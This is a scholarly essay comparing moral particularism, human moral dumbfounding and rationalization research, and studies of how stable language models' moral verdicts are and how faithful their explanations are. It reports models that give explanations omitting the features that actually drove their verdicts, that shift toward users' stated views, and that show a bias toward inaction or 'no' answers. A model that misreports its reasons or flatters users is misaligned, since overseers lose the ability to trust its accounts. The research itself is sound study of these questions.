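1. Moral verdicts depend on facts that people can describe without moral words. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong, learns that breaking the promise saved a life and thinks it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and thinks it wrong again.
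2. A word applies to a thing because of what the thing is like. "Right" cannot apply to one act and fail to apply to another that is exactly like it.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts they have never come across.
4. If right acts had nothing describable in common, the examples would give a learner no guidance about the next case.
5. Learners must therefore have picked up a pattern. Someone could in principle state the pattern, and the statement would be a moral principle. Anyone who denies that there is a pattern leaves the learning a mystery.

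Some particularists deny it. They hold that morality is "shapeless". In *Shapelessness and Predication Supervenience*, Tsu (2013) explains this as the claim that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have no natural feature in common, and finds the case against it unconvincing. The second step does not refute the claim, because every cruel act may be cruel because of its natural features even if those features differ from act to act.

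The fourth step is harder to reject, because learners do seem to need some basis for judging new cases. Dancy accepts that they notice similarities but denies that these must be of a kind only a generalist can accept. His comparison with "bird" was meant to show this. Trained networks make his reply more concrete, because a network can extend what it has learned to new cases without storing a list of conditions. Engineers can also watch it learn to do so, which makes the learning much less mysterious.

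But Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that the weights determine the network's answer in every case, so anyone with access to them could print out the exact pattern the network had learned. They would be right that a pattern exists. For a large language model, though, the printout would run to billions of numbers, and nobody could use it to decide whether a hospital's rule was fair. The disagreement is then about whether something so long counts as a principle. The original argument also concerned right acts, whereas a network trained on people's verdicts can reveal a pattern in what people call right, which may differ from what is right.

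### Guarini's small networks

Guarini trained small networks on moral cases and examined what they had learned. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini built the cases from six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge or the relief of extreme suffering. The network processes a case one phrase at a time, carrying forward what it has computed so far, and is trained to output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not.

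Guarini used 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing. He taught the network that people may let someone die to free themselves from a burden imposed on them, but may not kill for the same purpose. This distinction comes from the debate over Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which a kidnapped person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of the kidnapped person's kidneys. The training set contained only four cases of each kind, and the network extended the distinction to all 33 new cases of each kind.

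He then tried to isolate the effect of each feature. When he entered "Jack kills Jill" alone, the network classified the act as impermissible, although he had never trained it directly on a case like that. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden, the network classified the act as permissible. So killing appears to count against an act and freedom from a burden appears to count in its favour, and killing counts for more when both are present.

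An extreme holist could object that the combination, killing to gain freedom, works only as a whole, and that its parts contribute nothing separately. To answer this, Guarini examined the 24 numbers with which the network represents each case between input and output, treating them as a point in 24-dimensional space. The permissible cases separated from the impermissible ones along the direction in which the points varied most. Features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and freedom from a burden moved it towards the permissible end.

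Guarini also measured how close a case of killing for freedom lay to each group. He used Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely a group is spread. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations from the group's average, so a point 10 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 10 is closer than a point 6 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 2. By this measure, the case lay nearer to the permissible cases, even though the network finally classified the act as impermissible. Guarini attributes this to freedom outweighing killing at the intermediate stage, with the last set of weights reversing the balance without changing which way either feature counts. If the combination were an indivisible whole, its closeness to the permissible cases would be hard to explain.

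He concludes that contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an act", describe the network best. Such a standard gives a pro tanto reason, specifying whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he adds that these standards help explain how people can find one case more like a second than a third, because each standard is an attempt to put one dimension of similarity into words.

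These standards are only implicit in the network's weights. Guarini suggests that a second system could try to extract them and put them into words, but it could make mistakes, and then a judge's stated standards would not match its quick reactions. This might have happened when the hospital board asked for reasons.

The experiment shows that a network can learn from examples alone and still end up with something very like principles, but it does not refute Dancy. Guarini chose both the phrases and the right answers, and if killing counted the same way in all his cases, the network had nothing more holistic to learn. As Guarini acknowledges, Dancy's holism is also more moderate than the view that combinations are indivisible.

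### Standards too long to survey

Guarini calls a standard surveyable if someone could actually use it as a premise when deciding what to do. A long list of qualifications can make that impossible, depending on what the qualifications do.

Some circumstances only change how strongly a reason counts. Planning usually makes a killing worse. But in a war of self-defence, planning how to stay within the laws of war may make the killing less bad, because it keeps the violence from getting out of hand. Even if nobody could list all such circumstances, the principle "killing counts against an act" would still be useful, because it would tell people which way killing counts.

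Other qualifications stop a consideration from counting as a reason at all. If there were too many of these to survey, we could say only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't. A true principle might still include them all, but nobody could reason with it.

Language models' weights contain a complete account of how they judge, but no one could survey it. The right question about these models seems to be whether a short set of contributory standards would summarise their verdicts well. Researchers could test this, and particularists and generalists should expect different answers.

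### What probing shows

Yu and colleagues found directions inside 14 language models for five moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also looked for narrower components using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many more specific features. In one Llama model, some of the features for care respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Strengthening the ten features closest to a category changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire. In 17 of 20 comparisons, this had a larger effect than pushing the model's activity along the category's overall direction.

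These features resemble the dimensions that Guarini found, but the questionnaire measures how far a model endorses moral concerns in general. It does not show whether a concern such as care counts the same way in every case, which is what particularists and generalists disagree about. To test that, researchers would have to strengthen the same feature in many cases and see whether it always pushed the verdict in the same direction. A model could also recognise that a passage is about loyalty without treating loyalty as a reason for anything.

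*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* recorded the most active neurons in a small model on 54 moral prompts, along with automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Only about 5 percent of the neurons had descriptions related to ethics. On variations of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person instead of five, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third overall. On other dilemmas and policy questions, it typically ranked ninth.

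Many neurons with unremarkable descriptions could together carry out moral reasoning, and a very active neuron with an ethical description might have no effect on the answer, so it would be a mistake to infer that ethics contributes 5 percent of the model's judgment. The paper separately measures how common neurons with ethical descriptions are, how highly they rank, and what the model answers. It does not measure what causes the answer.

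### Changing the question without changing the case

Particularists admire judges who notice when a detail matters, such as a fever that makes a missed appointment a sign that the patient is careful. A judge who reacts to the font of the hospital's letter is not perceptive in this way. Particularists may seem unable to explain the difference, because if any feature can matter in some case, nobody can list the irrelevant ones in advance. The weather, for example, is irrelevant to most promises but matters to a promise to go sailing.

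Part of the difference can be judged without a list, because the waiting-list rule stays the same whatever order the board states the facts in, however it words its question and whatever format it requires for the answer. Particularists can accept that the same rule cannot be both right and wrong. If a model calls the rule wrong when asked one way and acceptable when asked another, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken.

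*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines how often this happens, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. Another model rewrote the posts in eleven ways, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites found the central conflict intact in every one. The researchers also varied the format of the request for a smaller sample.

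| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Removing, altering or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a short remark meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
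| Giving no instructions and letting the model respond freely | 55.0% |

The trivial edits made no more difference than chance, which is reassuring. Moving the instructions or changing the order of verdict and explanation did make a difference, although neither adds anything to the story. The figure for free responses is less certain, because a model had to sort them into verdicts, and two human raters agreed on only 66 percent of a sample. Still, when the models could respond freely, the share of verdicts that put the fault solely on the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent, and the models tended to offer support and practical advice instead. A hospital board that demanded a verdict and one that only described its rule could get different impressions of the same model.

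Third-person retellings changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, but point of view may explain only part of that effect. First-person retellings changed 21.3 percent, even though the original posts were already in the first person. Both versions also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the models may have been applying the forum's customs when they recognised it and some other standard when they did not.

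Verdicts were least stable in close cases. When the researchers altered the posts, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party. Four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format changed. When their reasoning included explicit rechecking under all three formats, their verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it included none. The most likely explanation is that hard cases lead to both the rechecking and the disagreement.

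Newer models had similar problems with the order of reasons. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with two Gemini models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, covering 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer. In each conversation, a simulated user gave one reason for an act and one against it. Reversing the order of the reasons flipped the model's recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24 percent.

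They did not repeat each conversation to see how often a model's answer changed by chance, so some of these flips may be random. But chance cannot explain why all four models favored whichever reason came last when the reasons arrived in separate messages. Perhaps the models treated the later message as a sign of what the user had come to believe, though a user's belief does not make an act right. When the user stated a view, the Gemini and GPT models shifted towards it by 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale on average, while Claude showed no significant shift.

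### Details that might matter

In the same conversations, remarks about the weather had no effect, but relevant new facts did. One such fact was that someone considering whether to expose a resort's unethical practices had no internet access and only two hours before leaving. New facts about everyday dilemmas moved the recommendations by as much as 0.66 on a scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In dilemmas that AI agents might face, Claude's recommendations moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured acting. Tennant and colleagues also count refusing to consider new moral information as a failure, but judging whether Claude was too rigid requires deciding how much the new facts should have counted.

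That difficulty arises whenever researchers change the case itself. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or made the victims family members of the person deciding. They also averaged over several question wordings and both answer orders so that neither would skew the results. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

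People reacted to the same details as the models, but to different degrees. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Most of the models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. A model whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people did. These results don't show who responded correctly. Someone who would smuggle medicine for her own child but not for a stranger may be recognising a special duty or being partial, and philosophers disagree about such cases.

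The effect of emotional wording is similarly ambiguous. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026), seven models rated acts on a seven-point scale, with and without a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". The most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, raised its ratings by an average of 1.21 points for positive emotions and lowered them by 1.15 for negative ones. Although remorse is a negative emotion, the models overall rated acts as more acceptable when it was mentioned. This is not obviously an error, since remorse suggests that a person understands what was wrong with the act.

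In a cleaner test, Saim and Jiang used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims, which should not make the unreasonable ones look better than the reasonable ones. But when the emotion was negative, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher in 20 percent of the sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 3 to 4 percent, regardless of the kind of emotion. The comparison with people involved only four raters, who differed too much to show how people in general react.

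### Testing the waiting-list verdict

The hospital board's model presents the opposite worry. Its verdict did not change when the board removed the three features the model had given as reasons. The model may have been responding to a fourth feature, or it may have a general tendency to object.

Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe two biases in language models that could produce such a verdict. The models they tested showed a stronger omission bias than people, favouring inaction even when acting would do more good. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" to moral questions, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Removing a patient from the list is an action, so omission bias would favour leaving the list alone even if an organ is later wasted. A model with either bias might reject the repaired rule without detecting a fault in it.

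Omission bias is not always a mistake, because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A preference for the word "no" has no such defence. The board can check for it by asking in one conversation whether the hospital may remove these patients, and in another whether the hospital must keep them. If the model answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other, and its verdict gives the board little reason to search for a fourth fault. The board should also repeat each question several times and vary the order of the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small changes most often altered the verdict in cases where a model also gave inconsistent verdicts when nothing had changed.

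## How well can people say why they reach their moral judgments?

To check whether someone has explained a judgment correctly, a psychologist needs another way of knowing what produced it. The usual method is to change one feature of a situation, see whether people's answers change, and then ask what influenced their answers. In experiments like this, people have confidently given explanations that were wrong. The results make it harder to tell how often people are wrong about why they reach their everyday moral judgments.

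### Stockings and detergent

The classic experiments on how well people can explain their judgments had little to do with morality. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

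In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

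People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect.

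Nisbett and Wilson infer from results like these that people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a reaction. On this view, people's explanations tend to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and wrong otherwise.

One of their examples does concern moral conduct. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

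Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the limits of their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. A student who said that her mother used Tide may have named a real cause and missed only the word pair that made the difference. The experiments also leave open whether people could do better, for instance with training and an instruction to pay attention while deciding.

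### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence about moral judgment comes from a small study never published in a peer-reviewed journal. For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged three stories, one about a man who could save his wife by stealing a drug, one about cannibalism and one about incest. The interviewers also invited them to drink juice that had been in contact with a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

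In the incest story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer playing devil's advocate answered each student's objections by pointing to these details. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer brought up the contraception. The share of students who thought Julie and Mark's behavior was acceptable rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent at the end, and the rest still condemned it. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that many people end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

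Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone keeps a verdict without being able to give a reason for it. The hospital board's interview with its model followed a similar pattern, except that the model's answers never included an admission that it had run out of reasons.

### How reasons travel between people

Haidt uses dumbfounding to support his social intuitionist model of moral judgment. He defines an intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without any awareness of the steps that led to it. He is describing how people judge and, unlike the philosophical intuitionists, does not claim that their intuitions are knowledge.

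Suppose Ana and Ben both hear a joke at a funeral. On Haidt's model, the usual sequence is as follows:

1. Ana immediately feels that the joke was cruel.
2. When Ben asks why, she looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made.
3. She gives Ben her arguments. One of them may change how the joke strikes him. If she mentions that the widow was standing right behind the speaker, he may suddenly feel that it was cruel too.
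4. Ana's disapproval also influences Ben directly, because people tend to adopt the judgments of their friends even without hearing an argument.

Ben may then answer with his own reasons, and these can give Ana a new intuition. Haidt adds two processes he thinks are less common. A person can reason her way to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or privately imagine being the widow and find that she feels differently.

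In Haidt's model, reasons do change moral judgments, but mostly other people's. People who cite him for the claim that moral reasoning is mere rationalization often stop after the model's second step. The third step, persuasion, resembles the kind of argument McDowell defended, in which someone redescribes an act so that a different detail stands out. Haidt is less hopeful than McDowell about such persuasion, which he thinks rarely succeeds, especially when both people start with strong and opposite feelings. He also warns that following intuition in public policy can have disastrous consequences. He offers the model only as a plausible alternative to the view that reasoning produces moral judgment.

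### Did the students really have no reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The students readily accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

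Royzman and colleagues then imitated the original interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. These 21 cited an average of two reasons from a printed list. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average fell to 0.3, and most chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as though the story were true.

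When the hospital board tells a model to suppose that missed appointments predict failed transplants very well, the model's answer may still reflect how hospitals usually are. The board would need to check that the model is judging the hospital as the board described it.

The original interviewers also assumed that only harm could make the act wrong. A third study surveyed 53 students over several weeks, and 42 percent of them thought that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. "It's incest" can be a reason for someone who holds that view, although an interviewer may hear it as a failure to give one. The study counted as candidates for dumbfounding only the 14 students who believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of them had disapproved of Julie and Mark. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one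 gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. The last kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2 percent.

That figure is probably too low. It leaves out everyone who had a suitable reason available, even if that reason played no part in the verdict. A student might disapprove of Julie and Mark out of disgust and then infer that they must come to harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that such a student still has a reason. They are right, and this is a good answer to the charge that people condemn the act for no reason at all. In the terms used for the hospital model, however, they have shown that the students had a justification without showing what caused the verdict.

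### Counting the dumbfounded

Cillian McHugh and other psychologists have since tried to measure dumbfounding in larger groups. In two of the studies reported in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20 and 16 percent of participants admitted to having no reason for their judgment. The figures rose to 32 and 24 percent when the researchers also counted people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong". Royzman would object to counting these people, since that may be a clumsy way of citing a moral rule.

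In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted people as dumbfounded only if they called an act wrong and explicitly admitted that they could not think of a reason. They tested 165 students in China, 181 people from India and 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. After reading counterarguments to their verdicts, participants chose whether to say that the act was not wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Among those who still called the act wrong, the share who could not think of a reason ranged from 15 percent, for Indian participants judging a man who steals a drug for his wife, to 45 percent, for Chinese students judging a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a corpse due for disposal. Dumbfounding therefore also occurred outside the West and in cases that did not involve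 sexual taboos.

These figures could be too high or too low. Anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it out, so admitting they had none saved some effort. But the researchers did not check the quality of the typed reasons. McHugh and colleagues also report that, in an earlier study, Royzman's test wrongly excluded people half the time, compared with less than 10 percent for their own stricter test. It seems safe to say that some people keep a verdict without a reason, and that they were a minority in most of these experiments.

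Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, raise a more basic objection to the approach. A student who condemns Julie and Mark may be applying the principle that siblings should not have sex. If so, she knows the reason for her verdict. She gets stuck because the interviewer wants her to justify the principle itself, and most people would also get stuck if asked why killing is worse than letting die.

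### Three principles people use

Cushman and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They first established which differences between cases changed people's verdicts, and only then asked whether people could name those differences. They tested three principles:

- Harming someone by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- Harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.
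- Harming someone through physical contact is worse than causing the same harm without it.

On a website, 332 participants rated how permissible various acts were on a seven-point scale. The cases came in 18 pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed in only one respect. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of it. Evan uses the man's death to save the five, while Dennis would have saved them even if the man had not been there. In all 18 pairs, participants on average rated the case that broke the relevant principle as worse, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

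The researchers then showed participants pairs on which their ratings had followed a principle, and asked them to justify the difference. They sorted the 526 usable answers into overlapping categories:

| What the participant did | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that explained the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Named a difference that did not explain them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
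| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Cited a mistake or facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People could usually say that acting seemed worse than failing to act, but only about a third of their answers adequately explained why they had judged Evan more harshly than Dennis. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button. When physical contact had influenced their judgments, people could often identify its influence but did not want to defend it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added, "that view is hard to justify now".

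The gap between the principles remained when Cushman and colleagues took into account the size of the differences in people's ratings. This check mattered because the average difference was half a point or less in five of the six pairs that tested means against side effects, so many people could have rated Evan's case worse by chance and had no principle to report. The researchers consider their method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it, because people who gave a good answer may have worked out the principle only when they saw the two cases side by side.

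This is the clearest evidence that people can make moral judgments on grounds they can't state. The grounds here are the distinction between means and side effects, which philosophers have discussed for centuries as the doctrine of double effect. Someone who varied the cases could identify this distinction even though the participants could not. The hospital board might likewise find the grounds of its model's judgments by varying the cases it gives the model.

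### Arguing for the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people would defend moral positions they had not taken. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements that said the opposite. The ratings had not changed, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to have strongly supported it.

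The researchers reversed two statements for each person. They counted a reversal as noticed if the person corrected the answer or later claimed to have felt something was wrong. Even by this generous standard, 69 percent missed at least one. Three independent raters who judged the transcripts agreed that 53 percent of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating.

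Some participants may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time, and then tried to explain the answer they saw. Experimenters also summarised each altered answer aloud ("so you do agree that...") before the discussion, which may have made it seem more settled. Even so, people produced convincing arguments for views they had rejected minutes earlier. A listener could not have told from these arguments that they had played no part in the original rating. The reasons people gave for their real answers may still have been true, since people may be able to report a true reason when there is one and invent a plausible one when there isn't.

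The result is also a problem for Haidt because, as Hall and colleagues point out, if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. In this experiment, the arguments people gave seem to have led them away from their first reactions.

### Why rationalization might be useful

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that the main function of reasoning is to convince other people, which may explain why people so readily invent reasons. Hall and colleagues connect this theory with their own results. On this theory, people's tendency to look mostly for arguments on their own side is not a defect, because each person makes the best case for a view and others, who are less attached to it, look for the weak points. A group can then reach a better answer than its members would have reached alone. Nobody needs to know what originally caused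 anyone's opinion, because the group is examining the reasons themselves.

The main difficulty is that listeners are attached to their own views too. Haidt describes an experiment in which students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their view and examined the others much more severely. When two such people argue, they may end up further apart. If everyone in the group already agrees, a bad argument may go unchallenged. Giving reasons helps people check each other's judgments only when they disagree and are willing to lose an argument.

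In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Cushman, the psychologist who had earlier studied the footbridge cases, argues that people learn something by rationalizing, even when no second person is involved. Much of what they do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which can contain useful information that conscious reasoning lacks. Suppose a baker always leaves her dough overnight because her teacher did, but when asked why, she says that it improves the flavour. That was not her reason. But the practice may have survived because it does improve the flavour, and once she believes this, she can use it when she invents a new recipe. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction. He also compares the process with reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

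Critics have attacked both the benefit of rationalization and the evidence for it. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts that psychologists have shown as much rationalization as Cushman assumes. Cushman's theory also has little direct evidence so far for predictions it ought to make, such as that people who rationalize more will plan better. People can learn from a habit only what went into it, so a person who grew up among prejudiced people and looks for the wisdom behind her moral reactions may find respectable-sounding reasons for a prejudice. A baker can check a habit by tasting the bread, but she would need some other way to test her reasons.

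### How much human judgment is inarticulable?

These experiments do not all measure the same thing. Researchers can directly measure whether people can state the actual grounds of a judgment only if they know some of those grounds. Nisbett and Wilson knew one of the causes in several of their experiments, and so did Cushman and colleagues. The studies of Julie and Mark mostly measure whether people can produce a justification under questioning. Many of the students Royzman interviewed had grounds they had simply not stated.

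The footbridge experiment provides the best figures on how well people explain their moral judgments, and these figures vary greatly from one principle to another. About two thirds of the answers failed to explain verdicts that depended on the difference between means and side effects, compared with about a fifth for acts and omissions. There is no reason to think that the average would apply to moral judgment in general, because the researchers chose the principles, and nobody has taken a representative sample of the moral judgments people make in a normal week. Many of those judgments probably concern lies, insults and broken promises, which are easy to notice and obviously relevant, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to report their influence correctly.

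People may be less able to explain how they weigh one consideration against another. W. D. Ross thought nobody could give a formula for this, and none of these experiments tested whether people can describe it. Someone might correctly say that she condemned an act because it broke a promise, without knowing why the promise counted for more than the good the act did.

This evidence gives only a little support to the argument that people are as opaque as machines. People sometimes judge on grounds they cannot state, and they can fluently and sincerely give the wrong ones. But how well they identify their grounds depends heavily on what influenced them, and a language model could fail to identify different influences, or fail far more often. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give people and models the same pairs of cases, find out which differences change the verdicts of each,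 and then ask both for their reasons.

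## Do the reasons an AI gives for a moral verdict show how it was reached?

Researchers test a language model's explanations much as Cushman and colleagues tested people's, by finding a difference that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can ask the same question many times in separate conversations, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. The results suggest that models' explanations reveal something about how they judge, but that explanations of moral choices may reveal less than explanations of other decisions.

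### Changing one thing at a time

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) illustrates the basic test with a reading task. A model reads two sentences, decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explains its answer. The researchers then insert a single word and ask again in a new conversation. In one example, inserting "exultantly" changed the answer from "neither" to "contradicts", and the new explanation mentioned the word. In another, the model went from 99.8 percent confidence in "neither" to 93.8 percent confidence in "follows" when "grayish" was inserted, but the explanation didn't mention the word. Someone who read only the explanation could not have known that "grayish" had changed the answer. Few people would have guessed it either, so researchers have to test changes rather than rely on their own sense of what is relevant.

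Following Jacovi and Goldberg, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from those that are merely plausible to readers, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers can test for faithfulness without knowing everything that influenced the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the training data, the model's general tendencies and chance all affect an answer in ways nobody can list. But if an inserted word is the only controlled difference between two questions, researchers can attribute a change in the answer to that word.

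There are several ways to turn the results into a score. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) defines the simplest one as

score = 1 − (changes that flipped the answer and went unmentioned ÷ all changes tried).

Suppose researchers try 100 changes, four of them flip the answer, and the model mentions none of the four. The model scores 0.96 despite failing in all four cases where it had something to disclose. The researchers therefore also report the share of flips that the explanation mentions, which is zero in this example. A graded version of the test also counts changes that shift the model's probabilities without flipping the answer. It measures the correlation between the size of each shift and whether the explanation mentions the change. The correlation is positive if the model tends to mention the changes with larger effects,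 and about zero if its mentions are unrelated to the size of the effect.

### The test on the waiting list

The hospital board's model returned the same verdict, that the rule was wrong, whatever the board changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also uses the insertion test, notes that an unchanged answer gives no information about whether the explanation is faithful. To learn what the verdict depends on, the board needs to find a change that shifts it, partly or completely.

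The board could put each version of the rule to the model 100 times and count its answers. The numbers below are invented to show how the board would interpret the results.

| Change to the rule | Answers calling it wrong | Explanations mentioning the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | – |
| Hospital sends a car and covers lost wages | 97 | 92 |
| Missed appointments predict failed transplants | 95 | 88 |
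| Every patient gets a hearing | 96 | 94 |
| All three | 93 | 90 |
| Removed patients can regain their old place | 41 | 6 |

On these numbers, the model's explanations nearly always mention transport, prediction and hearings, which hardly affect its verdict, but almost never mention the chance to return to the list, which affects it a great deal. The explanations would fail the graded test badly, even if every one was sensible and well written.

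The board should then ask the model whether permanence mattered. If the model says yes and can predict how it will judge other rules that let people return, it could have given this reason earlier but did not. A yes alone would prove little, because models often agree with whatever the user suggests. If the model says permanence did not matter, as the shoppers said of the stockings' position, then it could not name the feature that affected its verdict.

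The test has two weaknesses. First, an explanation can mention a change without treating it as a reason. "Even with free transport, the rule is too harsh" mentions transport only to dismiss it. Second, one change can imply others. If the hospital readmits patients, the model may also classify it as kinder in general. The board would need to test several different ways of letting patients return before it could be confident that permanence itself affected the verdict.

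### What models leave out

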